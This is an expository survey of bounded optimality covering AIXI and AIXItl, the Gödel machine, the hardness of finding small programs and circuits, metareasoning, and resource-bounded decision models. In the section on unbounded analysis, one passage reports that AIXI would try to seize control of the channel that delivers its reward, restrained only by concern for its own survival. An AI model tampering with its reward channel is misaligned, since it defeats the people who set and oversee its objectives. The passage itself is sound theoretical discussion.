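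Even AIXI can do badly. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. One button gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0 forever, and the environments differ only in which button is which. Any agent that does well in one fails completely in the other. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two environments when it chooses.

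### The time-bounded version

Hutter first considers the modest change of using only environment programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps. The agent still plans by working through every sequence of actions and percepts. With about 2^l × t steps, it would beat any brute-force chess program that takes t steps. Hutter dismisses this as useless because brute-force chess programs play very badly within a reasonable time limit.

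His second version, AIXItl, looks for good agent programs instead of good descriptions of the environment. Each candidate has to output a rating along with its action. The rating is an estimate of the reward that the candidate would collect if it stayed in control, as measured by AIXI's weighted sum. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Write out every string of P bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself, whatever the history. Collect the programs that these proofs are about.
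2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program for up to t steps on the history so far. If a program does not finish in time, set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

The proofs ensure that a rating can be too low but never too high. Without them, a program that always output a rating of one billion would win every time. Suppose three programs propose actions worth 9, 6 and 4, and rate them at 0, 5 and 4. AIXItl takes the second action, which has the highest rating. The first action is worth more, but its program cannot justify a high rating.

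That could easily happen with good programs. A neural network may choose strong chess moves without computing anything that would prove a lower limit on its expected score. Hutter doubts that complicated agents can produce good actions without justifying them in some way, but he concedes that this process might not yield a usable rating in reasonable time. Other excellent programs may always give accurate ratings but have no proof of this, or none as short as P bits.

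Another problem is that control can pass from one program to another at every step. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from a player with a different strategy. Switching may matter little if the environment consists of separate episodes, like the letters in the mail sorter, but a program interrupted in the middle of a long plan may leave a situation that no other program can handle.

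Hutter proves that AIXItl's chosen action always has a rating at least as high as the one any eligible program gives its own action. A program is eligible if it is at most l bits long, runs for at most t steps per action, and has a proof of at most P bits that it never overrates its actions. AIXItl needs about P² × 2^P steps to set up, and then about 2^l × t steps for every action.

Suppose a machine M has room for l-bit programs and performs t instructions per time step. AIXItl competes with the programs that M can run, but needs 2^l times M's speed. M would take about a million time steps to choose one action if l is 20, and about 10³⁰¹ if l is 1,000. AIXItl might still fit in M's program memory, because its length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × P. But as with the full minimax program for chess, M would take no action while its environment changed, so running AIXItl on M would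 not produce the behaviour it would show on a faster machine.

A machine 2^l times as fast could run AIXItl on time, but it could also run other programs that use the extra speed, and Hutter's theorem does not cover those. Treating 2^l as the constant k in asymptotic bounded optimality would require the kind of enormous k that Russell and Subramanian said would make the property worthless. The theorem is also about ratings, whereas their definition is about the reward an agent actually gets.

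Hutter says that the best conceivable result would be an agent that takes t steps and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that takes t steps. He suspects that no such agent exists. A bounded-optimal program could still exist, because Hutter's standard is stricter. He counts one agent as at least as intelligent as another only if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. If one chess program is better in openings and another in endgames, neither counts as at least as intelligent as the other. Bounded optimality gives each program a single average score, so one of the two must score higher or they must tie.

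The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, also relies on proofs but does not run all the candidates side by side. It starts with an ordinary program and spends part of its time looking for a proof that some change to its own code would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change. The change can also affect the proof search. The Gödel machine runs within the limits of its own hardware from the start. But it may never find a useful proof, in which case it does slightly worse than the original program would have done alone, because searching takes time.

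### Should theory start without limits?

Hutter first solves the problem for an agent with unlimited computing power, then scales the solution down. Russell and Subramanian doubt that this method leads to good designs. Hutter argues that the unlimited problem is worth solving because it isn't trivial. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy, he says, but it wouldn't tell anyone how to build a machine that drives a car or survives in the wild, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. He offers AIXI as such a statement and says it reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he admits these are very hard. His precedent is Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is also uncomputable. Scaling it down led to the Minimum Description Length principle, a practical rule that prefers whichever model gives the shortest description of the data.

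Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, have used the same method, which *Unbounded analysis* defends. Its main example is the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing on the board determines the opponent's next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a search through all legal continuations. No computer could complete it, but it showed what kind of work a chess program has to do. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, after several new ideas. Someone who, like Poe, can't describe a program even for an unlimited computer is confused about the problem itself. Having to work within a real machine's limits would only have made that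 confusion harder to clear up.

Russell calls perfect rationality a "nonstarter" as the objective of AI. He would begin with very restricted machines and environments, find the best program for them, and then extend the results, as he and Subramanian did with the mail sorter. The results are modest, but they concern programs that a machine can run. Hutter's supporters can reply that the mail sorter's designer already knew the quality of every rule and the distribution of deadlines. An agent in an unfamiliar world has no such knowledge, and AIXI was designed for that case.

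*Unbounded analysis* also argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less. This is true in the sense that a program that works within limits also works without them. But it does not follow that people have to find the unlimited solution first. Engineers have trained neural networks to detect pedestrians in images without first writing a perfect detector for an infinitely large computer. Chess is a favourable example for the unlimited approach because its rules are short and the ideal program is easy to state.

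A more persuasive argument is that exact definitions make it possible to find mistakes. Because AIXI is completely defined, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, and nobody could reply that they had meant a different agent. Hutter had discussed this problem himself, and he expected AIXI to resist interfering with its own reward when doing so would endanger its survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. People can dispute his prediction, but the definition ensures that they are discussing the same agent.

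The drawback is that a theory of unlimited agents can leave out what makes a problem hard. Anyone who can factor a large number can break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Hutter explains that this is easy for AIXI because the rule that recovers the message from the public key is short, and AIXI needs very little information to learn it. The computation would take far too long, but AIXI's definition does not account for computing time. Hutter regards this separation of learning from computing as one of his key insights. It does make the theory simpler, but it leaves out the computing time, which is the only thing that protects the message.

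*Unbounded analysis* describes a similar pitfall. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to build a successor, and the proposed solution is to simulate the successor exactly. The agent then has to be larger than its successor, so the solution fails if the successor is meant to be at least as capable. Assuming unlimited simulation removes the real question, which was how to trust something too complex to simulate. The suggested remedy is to identify what the assumption removed and add it as a new requirement. This works if someone notices the omission, but some questions mostly disappear without the limits. An unlimited chess player never has to decide when to stop thinking, so a theory of such players can't explain how to make that decision.

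Vanessa Kosoy takes a position between the two sides. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she starts from AIXI, which she considers a useful toy model, and lists its flaws, beginning with its lack of computational limits. The obvious fix, limiting the programs that AIXI uses to describe its environment, typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow.

Kosoy also explains why limited agents need a different theory and not just faster code. To plan efficiently, a limited agent generally has to use descriptions of the world that it can simulate itself. The real world is more complex than any of these, particularly if it contains other equally capable agents. The descriptions the agent considers therefore don't include the true environment, and results that assume they do no longer apply. Kosoy reports that researchers understand this situation much less well for agents that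 act than for agents that only predict.

Building in the limits from the start has not solved the general problem either. Efficient methods with good guarantees exist for some simple environments, such as those with few states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, these environments are too simple to describe the real world, and the methods usually lack a bias toward simple explanations. They also assume that every mistake is reversible. Without this assumption, approximating the best policy is NP-hard even when the agent has only a few deterministic possibilities to consider.

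The two approaches can be combined, because bounded optimality requires a distribution over environments and AIXI includes one. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of any policy as essentially its expected reward under AIXI's weights. On a finite machine, some program has the highest score on this measure, even though AIXI is uncomputable and nobody can calculate the scores exactly. That program would be bounded-optimal for an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings. However, which program scores highest depends on the programming language used to measure the length of the environment programs, and Kosoy notes that no theorem usefully limits how much changing the language can alter the scores.

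## How hard it is to find the best program

Every finite machine has a best program for a given task environment. Finding it is design-time search, which happens before anyone uses the program. The computation that the program does between receiving a percept and acting has a different time limit. The mail sorter's designer can spend a weekend choosing a sequence of networks, but the chip then has a few seconds per letter. Both the search and the program's own computation can be too hard to do perfectly.

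### Fitting a program into a small memory

Suppose a designer has a list of m situations and the right action, 0 or 1, for each. The machine has s bits of program memory and can take t steps per decision. The problem is to decide whether any program within these limits gets all m situations right. The computer scientist Ker-I Ko introduced this problem in 1991 under the name MINLT. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed program by running it on each situation for t steps. Trying every program takes up to 2^s × m × t steps, which is infeasible even when s is only 100.

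Ko's problem is a special case of finding a bounded-optimal program. In this case, the environment presents one of the m situations at random, and the program scores 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The best program's expected score is 1 exactly when some program chooses the right action in all m situations. A fast general method for finding bounded-optimal programs would therefore solve Ko's problem, because one could test whether the program it returns has an expected score of 1.

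Ko asked whether his problem was NP-hard. Most proofs in complexity theory still work if every program can call the same extra subroutine in a single step, whatever that subroutine computes. Ko showed that no proof of this kind could establish that his problem was NP-hard. Three decades later, Hirahara (2022) found a different kind of proof in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. It uses random choices, so an efficient method for Ko's problem would give an efficient method, with a small chance of error, for every problem in NP.

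Hirahara's theorem also covers designers who would settle for much less than the best program. The designer receives a complete description of the environment, in the form of a circuit that generates situations of n bits together with their right actions. It is NP-hard to tell which of these holds:

- some fast program of s bits is always right
- no program of up to s × n^ε bits is right noticeably more than half the time, even if it can run forever

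Here ε shrinks slowly as n grows, so n^ε eventually exceeds any constant but grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Suppose a method always found a program that scored at least 0.51 whenever a perfect one existed, and the program it found could use twice as much memory as the perfect one. That method could still be used to solve every problem in NP.

In these environments, some good programs are easy to find. When a perfect s-bit program exists, the right action depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. A designer can quickly find a suitable set of positions by solving linear equations. Writing down the set takes about n bits for n-bit situations, so a program for 1,000-bit situations needs slightly more than 1,000 bits of memory. The search becomes hard when memory is limited to, say, 100 bits, because the designer must then determine whether the rule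 would fit, as it might if the positions followed a pattern such as every third bit.

Hirahara's proof uses environments built around long random strings. The right action is in effect encrypted, and a program can decrypt it only if it contains enough of the right strings. Random strings cannot be compressed, so a small program has room for only a few. Finding the smallest program then amounts to finding the smallest set of strings that decrypts the action, which is NP-hard.

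### Worst cases and typical cases

Few real environments contain encrypted answers of this kind. NP-hardness applies to methods that must work for every environment, so it doesn't establish whether hard environments are rare.

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which kinds of problem are hard. In one of them, Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case but all are easy on typical inputs. Nobody yet knows which world is ours (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, 2026). Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if NP problems are easy on average, learning from examples is feasible whenever a reasonably small circuit can generate the situations. So finding the best program could be NP-hard, and designers could still nearly always find a good one. Hirahara notes that increasing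 the factor n^ε in his theorem to 1.01n would show that we do not live in Heuristica.

Cryptography gives a reason to expect some typical searches to be hard too, at least for a designer who has only examples. A pseudorandom function is a short program that uses a secret key. Its outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power. Suppose the right action in each situation is the output of such a function. A program that contains the key scores 1, but a designer who sees only examples cannot feasibly find a program that does noticeably better than guessing. The person who chose the key already knows the best program, so the difficulty of the search depends on what the designer knows, as well as on the machine and the environment.

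It is also possible to know that a good program exists without having it. For example, a test can recognize compressible data without producing the short program that generates it. But such tests can still help indirectly in finding a good program. Many results in the survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira turn a procedure that separates structured data from random data into a learning algorithm.

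### The smallest circuit for a table

A hardware designer faces a similar problem with logic gates in place of program bits. Suppose an alarm should sound when at least two of three sensors x, y and z are on. A table of the right output for each combination has eight rows, and a circuit with four gates computes it:

(x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y))

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) asks whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a given table. It is in NP, because checking a circuit against the table is easy. Leonid Levin is reported to have delayed publishing his 1973 paper on NP-completeness because he hoped to prove that MCSP is NP-complete. Whether it is NP-complete was still an open question in July 2026, when *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) discussed what would count as progress on it.

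Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai explained in 2000 why hardness is difficult to prove. A proof would normally give a procedure that turns any logical formula into a table that has a small circuit exactly when the formula can be satisfied. For an unsatisfiable formula, the procedure would have to output a table that is guaranteed to need a large circuit, and constructing such tables without randomness is a famous unsolved problem. A randomized procedure can produce them easily, because almost every random table needs a large circuit, but Hirahara and Osamu Watanabe found evidence that a proof using randomness would also be difficult.

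Researchers have proved several partial results. *NP-hardness of testing equivalence to sparse polynomials and to constant-support polynomials* (Baraskar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the problem is NP-hard for certain restricted circuits, such as an OR of several ANDs. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) proves a hardness result for a setting where a fixed random function is freely available.

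Other results rest on unproved assumptions. In 2025 Hirahara and Rahul Ilango gave a conditional proof for MCSP itself, using a reduction that takes slightly more than polynomial time. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) uses what appear to be much weaker assumptions, one from cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. Its result is for a version in which the designer receives a circuit that generates rows of the table instead of the table itself.

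MCSP requires a right output for every possible input. Most environments produce only some of the percepts that a machine could receive, and the designer does not care what the machine does with the others. For example, if two of the alarm's sensors can never be on together, two rows of the table can stay blank. Hirahara proved that the version with blanks is NP-hard, as is even estimating the size of the smallest circuit to within a factor that grows slowly with the length of the table. This version is closer to the designer's problem, so the open status of MCSP gives little reason to expect that problem to be easy. A fast method for MCSP would guarantee the smallest circuit only for complete tables, and a complete table for 30-bit percepts has about a billion rows.

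The table below compares these problems. The entries marked NP-hard depend on randomized reductions.

| What the designer has | What the designer looks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of right actions | A small, fast program that fits them | NP-hard |
| A complete table | A small circuit | Open |
| A table with blanks | A small circuit | NP-hard |
| A string | A small program that prints it in a given time | Not known to be NP-hard |
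| A string with blanks | A small program that prints a matching string in a given time | NP-hard |

Allowing fewer kinds of program can make the search easier, but it doesn't always, as the hardness result for an OR of ANDs shows. It helped with the mail sorter because the designer could build the best sequence out of the best shorter ones.

### Monotone circuits and the failed hypothesis

A monotone circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, so switching on another input can never switch the output off. The alarm circuit above is an example. Cavalar and colleagues show that it is hard to tell whether a small monotone circuit fits a list of examples, even if a very rough answer is enough. For instance, a designer might know that either a monotone formula of size 100 fits all the examples or no monotone circuit of size 1,000,000 does, and it would still be hard to tell which. (A formula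 is a circuit that uses the output of each gate only once.) The theorem holds when the larger size is any fixed power of the smaller one. This is a much wider gap than in Hirahara's theorem, though it applies only to monotone circuits.

The method starts with a logical formula F that has n variables. It builds a second formula, which describes a supposed short proof that F is contradictory, and converts this second formula into a set of examples. If F can be satisfied, a small monotone formula fits the examples; otherwise, even a very large monotone circuit does little better than guessing. The conversion takes about 2^√n steps, up to a constant in the exponent.

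Because the conversion is slow, the theorem needs a strong assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomized algorithms. Under this assumption, any method needs about N^(log N) steps for an N-bit list of examples, again up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^N.

The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 refuted that assumption, so the theorem as stated no longer establishes anything. But the hardness result probably survives in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, for any fixed ε above 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are not fast enough to refute SH. The paper shows that many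 older hardness results still hold under SH, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

Their list does not include monotone circuits, but their method covers slow conversions and randomized algorithms. Applying it here should give a bound of about N^((log N)^(1−ε)) under the randomized version of SH. If N is a million bits, and ignoring constants, the original bound is about 2⁴⁰⁰ steps and the weaker one with ε = 0.1 is about 2²⁹⁶.

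If a machine can run only monotone circuits, finding its best program from examples probably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, even if the designer is allowed to use a much larger chip. This result does not apply to ordinary chips, because a circuit with NOT gates might fit the same examples and be easier to find.

### Deadlines that the designer can only look up

The work of designing the mail sorter can also grow exponentially with the number of networks. With run times of 1 to 40 seconds, the dynamic programme had to handle only 820 finishing times. If the run times are 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, every set of networks finishes at a different time, so 40 networks have about a trillion possible finishing times.

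Binder showed that a designer who can only look up the deadline probability P(t) at individual times may need exponentially many lookups to find the best sequence. When several sequences are almost equally good, a small difference in P at a time the designer has not looked up can determine which is best.

Binder's bound counts lookups rather than steps of computation, so it holds whether or not P equals NP and however fast the computer is. Knowing more about the distribution would lower it, as the faster methods for uniform and exponential deadlines show.

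### Learning as the designer

Russell and Subramanian also consider leaving part of the design to a learning algorithm. For each possible run time, the algorithm trains a network on sample letters. The designer then measures each trained network's quality on other letters and uses these measurements to compute the best sequence.

Their Theorem 7 limits how much this can lose. Suppose each trained network's quality is within ε of the best that any network of its type and run time could achieve, and each measured quality is within ε_q of the true one. The value of the resulting program is then at most

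ε + 2ε_q

below that of the best program made from networks of these types.

The first term arises because a program's value is a sum of its networks' qualities, each weighted by the chance that the machine will use that network's answer. These chances add up to at most 1, so lowering every quality by up to ε lowers the value by at most ε. The second term comes from measurement errors, which can make the chosen sequence look better than it is by up to ε_q and the best one look worse by up to ε_q.

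If ε is 0.05 and ε_q is 0.01, the program is at most 0.07 below the best. By a standard statistical bound, the designer needs about 45,000 test letters to be 99% sure that none of the measurements of the 40 networks is off by more than 0.01. With an ε_q of 0.05, about 1,800 letters are enough, but the program could be as much as 0.15 below the best.

The theorem assumes that letters are independent and that the training letters come from the same distribution as the letters in use. The designer must also know the run times and the distribution of deadlines. The strongest assumption is that the learning algorithm gets within ε of the best network of each type, even when no network of that type is perfect. Theorists call this agnostic learning. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for many classes of rule, and if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, none exists for sufficiently general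 classes. Theorem 7 shows that a good learner is enough to produce a good design, but not that such a learner can run in a reasonable time.

### The value of a computation

The program also has to choose what to compute as it runs. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations like actions and choosing them by their expected utility. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent will choose afterward, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the time the computation takes.

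Suppose a chess player has a quiet move worth 0.6 points and a sacrifice that she currently values at 0.5. A minute of analysis would show that the sacrifice is worth either 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks these are equally likely. She will sacrifice if it is worth 0.9 and play the quiet move otherwise. Her expected score after the analysis is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is 0.15 more than she would get by moving now. If having one minute less later in the game lowers her expected score by 0.05, the net gain from the analysis is 0.10.

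A computation improves the choice only if it can change what the agent does. If the analysis could only change her estimate to 0.55 or 0.45, she would play the quiet move either way, so the computation would be worth −0.05, even though it would make her estimate more accurate.

A player who evaluates computations one at a time can go wrong. For example, a different sacrifice wins if two possible replies both fail, and loses otherwise. Each reply fails with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and checking one deducts 0.02 points. If the player checks one reply and it fails, the sacrifice is worth 0.5, still less than the quiet move's 0.6. Either check on its own therefore has a value of −0.02, so the player stops thinking and plays the quiet move.

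But the two checks together are worthwhile. If the first reply fails, checking the second gives her an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.78. Before the first check, her expected score is therefore 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.67, compared with 0.60 for moving immediately.

### Planning what to think about

This calculation treats thinking as a sequential decision problem. The state is what the agent believes about its options. At each step the agent either performs another computation, which takes time and changes the state, or stops and acts. An ideal policy specifies what to do in every state.

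Nicholas Hay, Russell and colleagues developed this approach in *Selecting Computations* (2012), focusing on programs that evaluate a move by simulating many games from it. Such programs often chose which move to simulate next with methods designed for slot machines, where a gambler wants to win as much as possible while learning which machine is best. But losing a simulated game only uses up time, and what matters is the move the program finally plays. Hay and colleagues designed rules for improving that final choice, and these did better than the slot-machine methods in single decisions and in Go. They also gave an example in which a program following an ideal policy might never stop computing.

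Computing the ideal policy is usually infeasible. For example, if a chess position has 30 legal moves and the analysis of each can be in any of 10 states, there are 10³⁰ combined states.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2003 that several basic versions of the problem are hard. In one version, which is NP-complete, an agent divides a fixed amount of thinking time among separate tasks and knows how much each would benefit from any given amount. Suppose the agent has 10 minutes, and one task yields 6 points after 6 minutes, while two others each yield 5 points after 5 minutes. If the agent starts with the task that offers the most points, it has too little time left for either of the others and gets 6 points instead of 10. With many tasks, there are a huge number of combinations to consider. The problem is hard because the points come in sudden jumps. If every extra minute on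 a task brought less than the one before, the agent could give each minute to the task where it helped most.

In a second version, the agent has to choose one action and can spend time investigating any of them. The problem is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is very simple. In a third, the agent picks a limited number of computations or observations to find out what state the world is in. This problem is in general PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. Cognitive scientists raise similar results as an objection to theories that people make the best use of their limited thinking time.

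Practical systems use approximations. Russell and Wefald worked out parts of the metareasoning in advance so a program could quickly estimate how a computation would affect its choice. Russell and Subramanian consider methods like this useful but see no reason to think the approximations are optimal in any sense.

### Does choosing among programs end the regress?

The plan to check both replies raises the player's expected score by 0.07. If working out this plan during the game lowered her expected score by 0.10, she would do better to play the quiet move at once. She could first consider whether planning was worthwhile, but that would take time too, and so would deciding whether to consider it. Each level of reasoning needs another to justify it, and the levels themselves don't determine where to stop.

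Russell and Subramanian argue that this difficulty "can only be resolved by thinking about the design of the agent program". A program's value V already includes the loss from all its computation, at every level. In the example, a program that plays the quiet move at once scores 0.60. One that works out a plan and then follows it scores 0.57, which is 0.67 minus 0.10 for working out the plan. A third program, with a fixed rule to check one reply and, if that fails, check the other, scores highest at 0.67. It does not compute whether the rule is justified, and doing so would lower its score.

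This is correct as a point about the definition. A best program exists whether or not any part of the agent calculates which one it is, so there is no regress.

The obvious objection is that bounded optimality moves the work to the designer, who also has limited time. The designer has to choose a search method and decide when to stop searching, and those decisions take time too. Hirahara's theorem shows that the designer's problem is not easy in general. One could apply the same definition to the designer's computer and look for the best program it could run to produce designs. Such a program exists, but someone would have to find it too. Bounded optimality therefore ends the regress for someone who wants to judge agents, but not for someone who wants instructions for building one.

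Moving the work to the designer can still save a great deal. The player would lose 0.10 points to planning in every game, whereas a designer works out the rule once. If the same kind of position comes up 10,000 times, the rule gains 700 points, which could justify a long search. The savings depend on how often similar decisions recur, and if a decision comes up only once, the designer's work benefits only that decision. An agent in circumstances that its designer did not foresee may also have to revise its own program, doing the design work under its own deadlines.

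Russell and Subramanian compare their view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the example of a philosophy department choosing its procedure for admitting PhD students. Dennett concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, and he was interested in how a department might settle on a procedure. It could start with a workable one and revise it each year until no further change seemed worth the trouble. The department would have no proof that its procedure was the best, or that it had stopped revising at the right time.

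## Limiting computation or charging for it: results from game theory and economics

Bounded optimality assumes that the machine is fixed, but a designer who rents computing time can always buy more. Game theorists began to study both situations in the 1980s. In 1985 Abraham Neyman limited the size of the machines players could use but did not charge for them. A year later Ariel Rubinstein let players choose machines of any size but charged more for larger ones. Both used finite automata and measured size by the number of states.

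A price that can vary with the number of states can reproduce any limit. An agent will use at most N states if the first N are free and the next one costs more than the whole game is worth. A constant price per state does not always work. Suppose the best automaton scores 0.50 with one state, 0.52 with two and 0.80 with three. An agent limited to two states will use both, but no constant price leads it to choose two, because the price would have to be at most 0.02 for the second state to be worth buying and at least 0.28 for the third not to be. A constant price can reproduce every limit if each added state raises the best score by less than the one before.

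### Paying for a program

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, define a decision problem in which the agent chooses a Turing machine M, and M chooses the action. The problem has these parts:

- a state of the world s and an input t, which the authors call the agent's type, with a joint probability Pr(s, t)
- the output O(M, s, t), which is the action M takes
- the complexity C(M, s, t), which can stand for running time, memory, the number of states or even how hard M is to think of
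- a utility u(s, t, a, c), which depends on the action a and the complexity c

The expected utility of a machine is

EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

and the agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility from a given set. If utility does not depend on complexity and the set contains just the programs that one computer can run, this is the problem of finding a bounded-optimal program for a single decision.

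In their main example, the agent receives a number below 2⁴⁰ and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer is worth 10, and passing is worth 1. The complexity, which is subtracted in full from the agent's payoff, is 0 if the machine finishes within 2²⁰ steps and 10 otherwise. Suppose that a wrong answer loses 1,000, that all numbers are equally likely, and that the agent thinks a certain exact test has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time.

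| Machine | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not prime" | −27.8 |
| Pass immediately | 1 |
| Run the exact test to the end | 6.67 |
| Run the exact test, but pass if it has not finished by the deadline | 7 |

Always answering "not prime" is right for about 96% of the numbers, but the penalty for being wrong on the other 4% is too large. A test that always finishes in time but sometimes errs must be right more than 99.7% of the time to beat the last machine in the table.

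The 2/3 in this example is hard to justify in ordinary probability theory. Whether a number is prime is a mathematical fact, and so is how long a program runs on it. The number 8,633 is 89 × 97, so there is no possible state of the world in which it is prime. An agent that gave probability only to possible states would be certain that 8,633 is not prime, and its best machine would print "not prime". Making the agent choose a machine before it sees the number would not help, because how often a program is right over all numbers below 2⁴⁰ is also a mathematical fact.

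Halpern and Pass therefore include "impossible" states, such as ones in which 8,633 is prime or a program halts sooner than it really does. An agent that thinks a test has a 2/3 chance of finishing in time assigns a total probability of 2/3 to the states in which the test finishes in time. Similarly, Savage's bettor could assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible value of a remote digit of π.

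The definition does not specify which of these probabilities are reasonable, and working them out also takes computation. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) acknowledge that they do not charge the agent for this computation or for finding the best machine. They suggest a version in which the agent starts with a few machines it understands and can choose to think of more. Bounded optimality does not need impossible states because it scores a program by how well it actually does, but a designer who has to choose a program without knowing its score needs them or something like them.

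Charging for computation also gives value to information that would otherwise have none. Suppose a secret number is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination provide no evidence about the secret number, so they have no value in standard decision theory. But an agent with time for 2²⁰ attempts is certain to open the safe if it knows those digits, and has about a one-in-a-million chance if it doesn't.

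### Paying for evidence

Halpern and Pass use their model to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. An agent has to guess a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each of which matches the bit with a fixed probability, but reading each one takes a little effort. After enough signals, reading another is no longer worth the effort, so the agent ignores all later evidence.

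For example, suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.05, and a correct guess is worth 1. The best rule is to keep reading signals until one answer leads by two. This takes about 3.4 signals on average and gives the right answer 84% of the time, for a score of 0.67. Stopping at a lead of one scores 0.65, and waiting for a lead of three scores 0.61.

Two people who follow this rule can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Ann starts out leaning towards 0, as if she had already read one signal for it, and Bob leans equally towards 1. The signals are 0, 1, 1, 1. After the first signal, Ann is two ahead for 0, so she stops and guesses 0. Bob is level, so he reads two more signals, both 1, and guesses 1.

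This shows that a small cost is enough to produce the bias, but it doesn't establish that the cost causes the bias in people, and psychologists have other explanations. Someone would also have to measure the cost before using the model to predict how many signals a person will read.

### Deciding with only a few memory states

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, derives similar behaviour from a limit on memory. The world is either good or bad and does not change. The agent receives a signal in every round, and each round has a small chance of being the last, after which the agent must make one decision. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each type, but Wilson's agent is an automaton with N states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count.

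*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes the best such automaton for an agent that expects many rounds. Its states form a line from 0 to N − 1. The strongest signal for "good" may move it one state towards 0, and the strongest signal for "bad" may move it one state towards N − 1. It ignores all other signals. Once it reaches either end state, a contrary signal moves it out only with a very low probability.

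Stickiness improves accuracy in a small example with three states and two signals. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and the agent guesses at random if it ends in the middle state. In the long run, an automaton that moves on every signal is right 75% of the time, while one that leaves an end state on only one in ten contrary signals is right 83% of the time. As the probability of leaving falls towards zero, accuracy approaches 84%, provided there are enough rounds. An automaton that never left an end state would be right only 70% of the time, because its first signal would determine its final guess.

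The order of the evidence matters to this automaton, although it would not matter to an agent that could count. Suppose the world is bad, and two five-state automata start in states 1 and 2. The first strong signal favours "good" and moves them to states 0 and 1. All later signals favour "bad". The first automaton is now in a sticky state and may well stay there, while the second moves steadily up to state 4. If they have to decide at that point, the first chooses the action for "good" and the second the action for "bad". (Halpern and colleagues give the two decisions the other way round, which does not fit the transition rule they describe.)

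Ann ignored the later signals because reading them was not worth the effort. The first automaton receives all the signals but has too little memory to record how many it has received. More memory would help. Wilson proves in the supplement to her paper that each extra state strictly raises the best achievable payoff, under a certain condition on the signals.

### When the world can change

Halpern and colleagues also study a world that switches between good and bad. In every round the agent chooses a safe action, which pays 0, or a risky one, which pays 1 if the world is good and −1 if it is bad. The agent never sees its payoff, and it receives a signal only when it takes the risky action. An investor who has left the market has a similar problem if investing again is the only way to find out how the market is doing.

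Their automaton takes the safe action in state 0 and the risky action in all other states. A good signal moves it up one state and a bad signal moves it down one. It receives no signals in state 0, so it occasionally moves to state 1 at random to try the risky action again. End states that are hard to leave would be a mistake here, because the agent has to notice when the world changes.

In their test, the world switched with probability 0.001 per round. The automaton reacted to one good signal, which had probability 0.4 in a good world and 0.1 in a bad one, and to one bad signal with these probabilities reversed. With two states, it earned more than 0.15 per round. A hand calculation that ignores the rounds just after a switch gives a similar figure. If the automaton leaves state 0 with probability 0.2 in either world, it spends 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 of its time on the risky action in a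 good world and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 in a bad one. Since the world is good half the time, it earns ½ × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.17 per round.

With five states, it earned more than 0.4. An agent that always knew the condition of the world would earn 0.5, because it would gain 1 in the good half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. Always playing risky and always playing safe both earn 0 on average.

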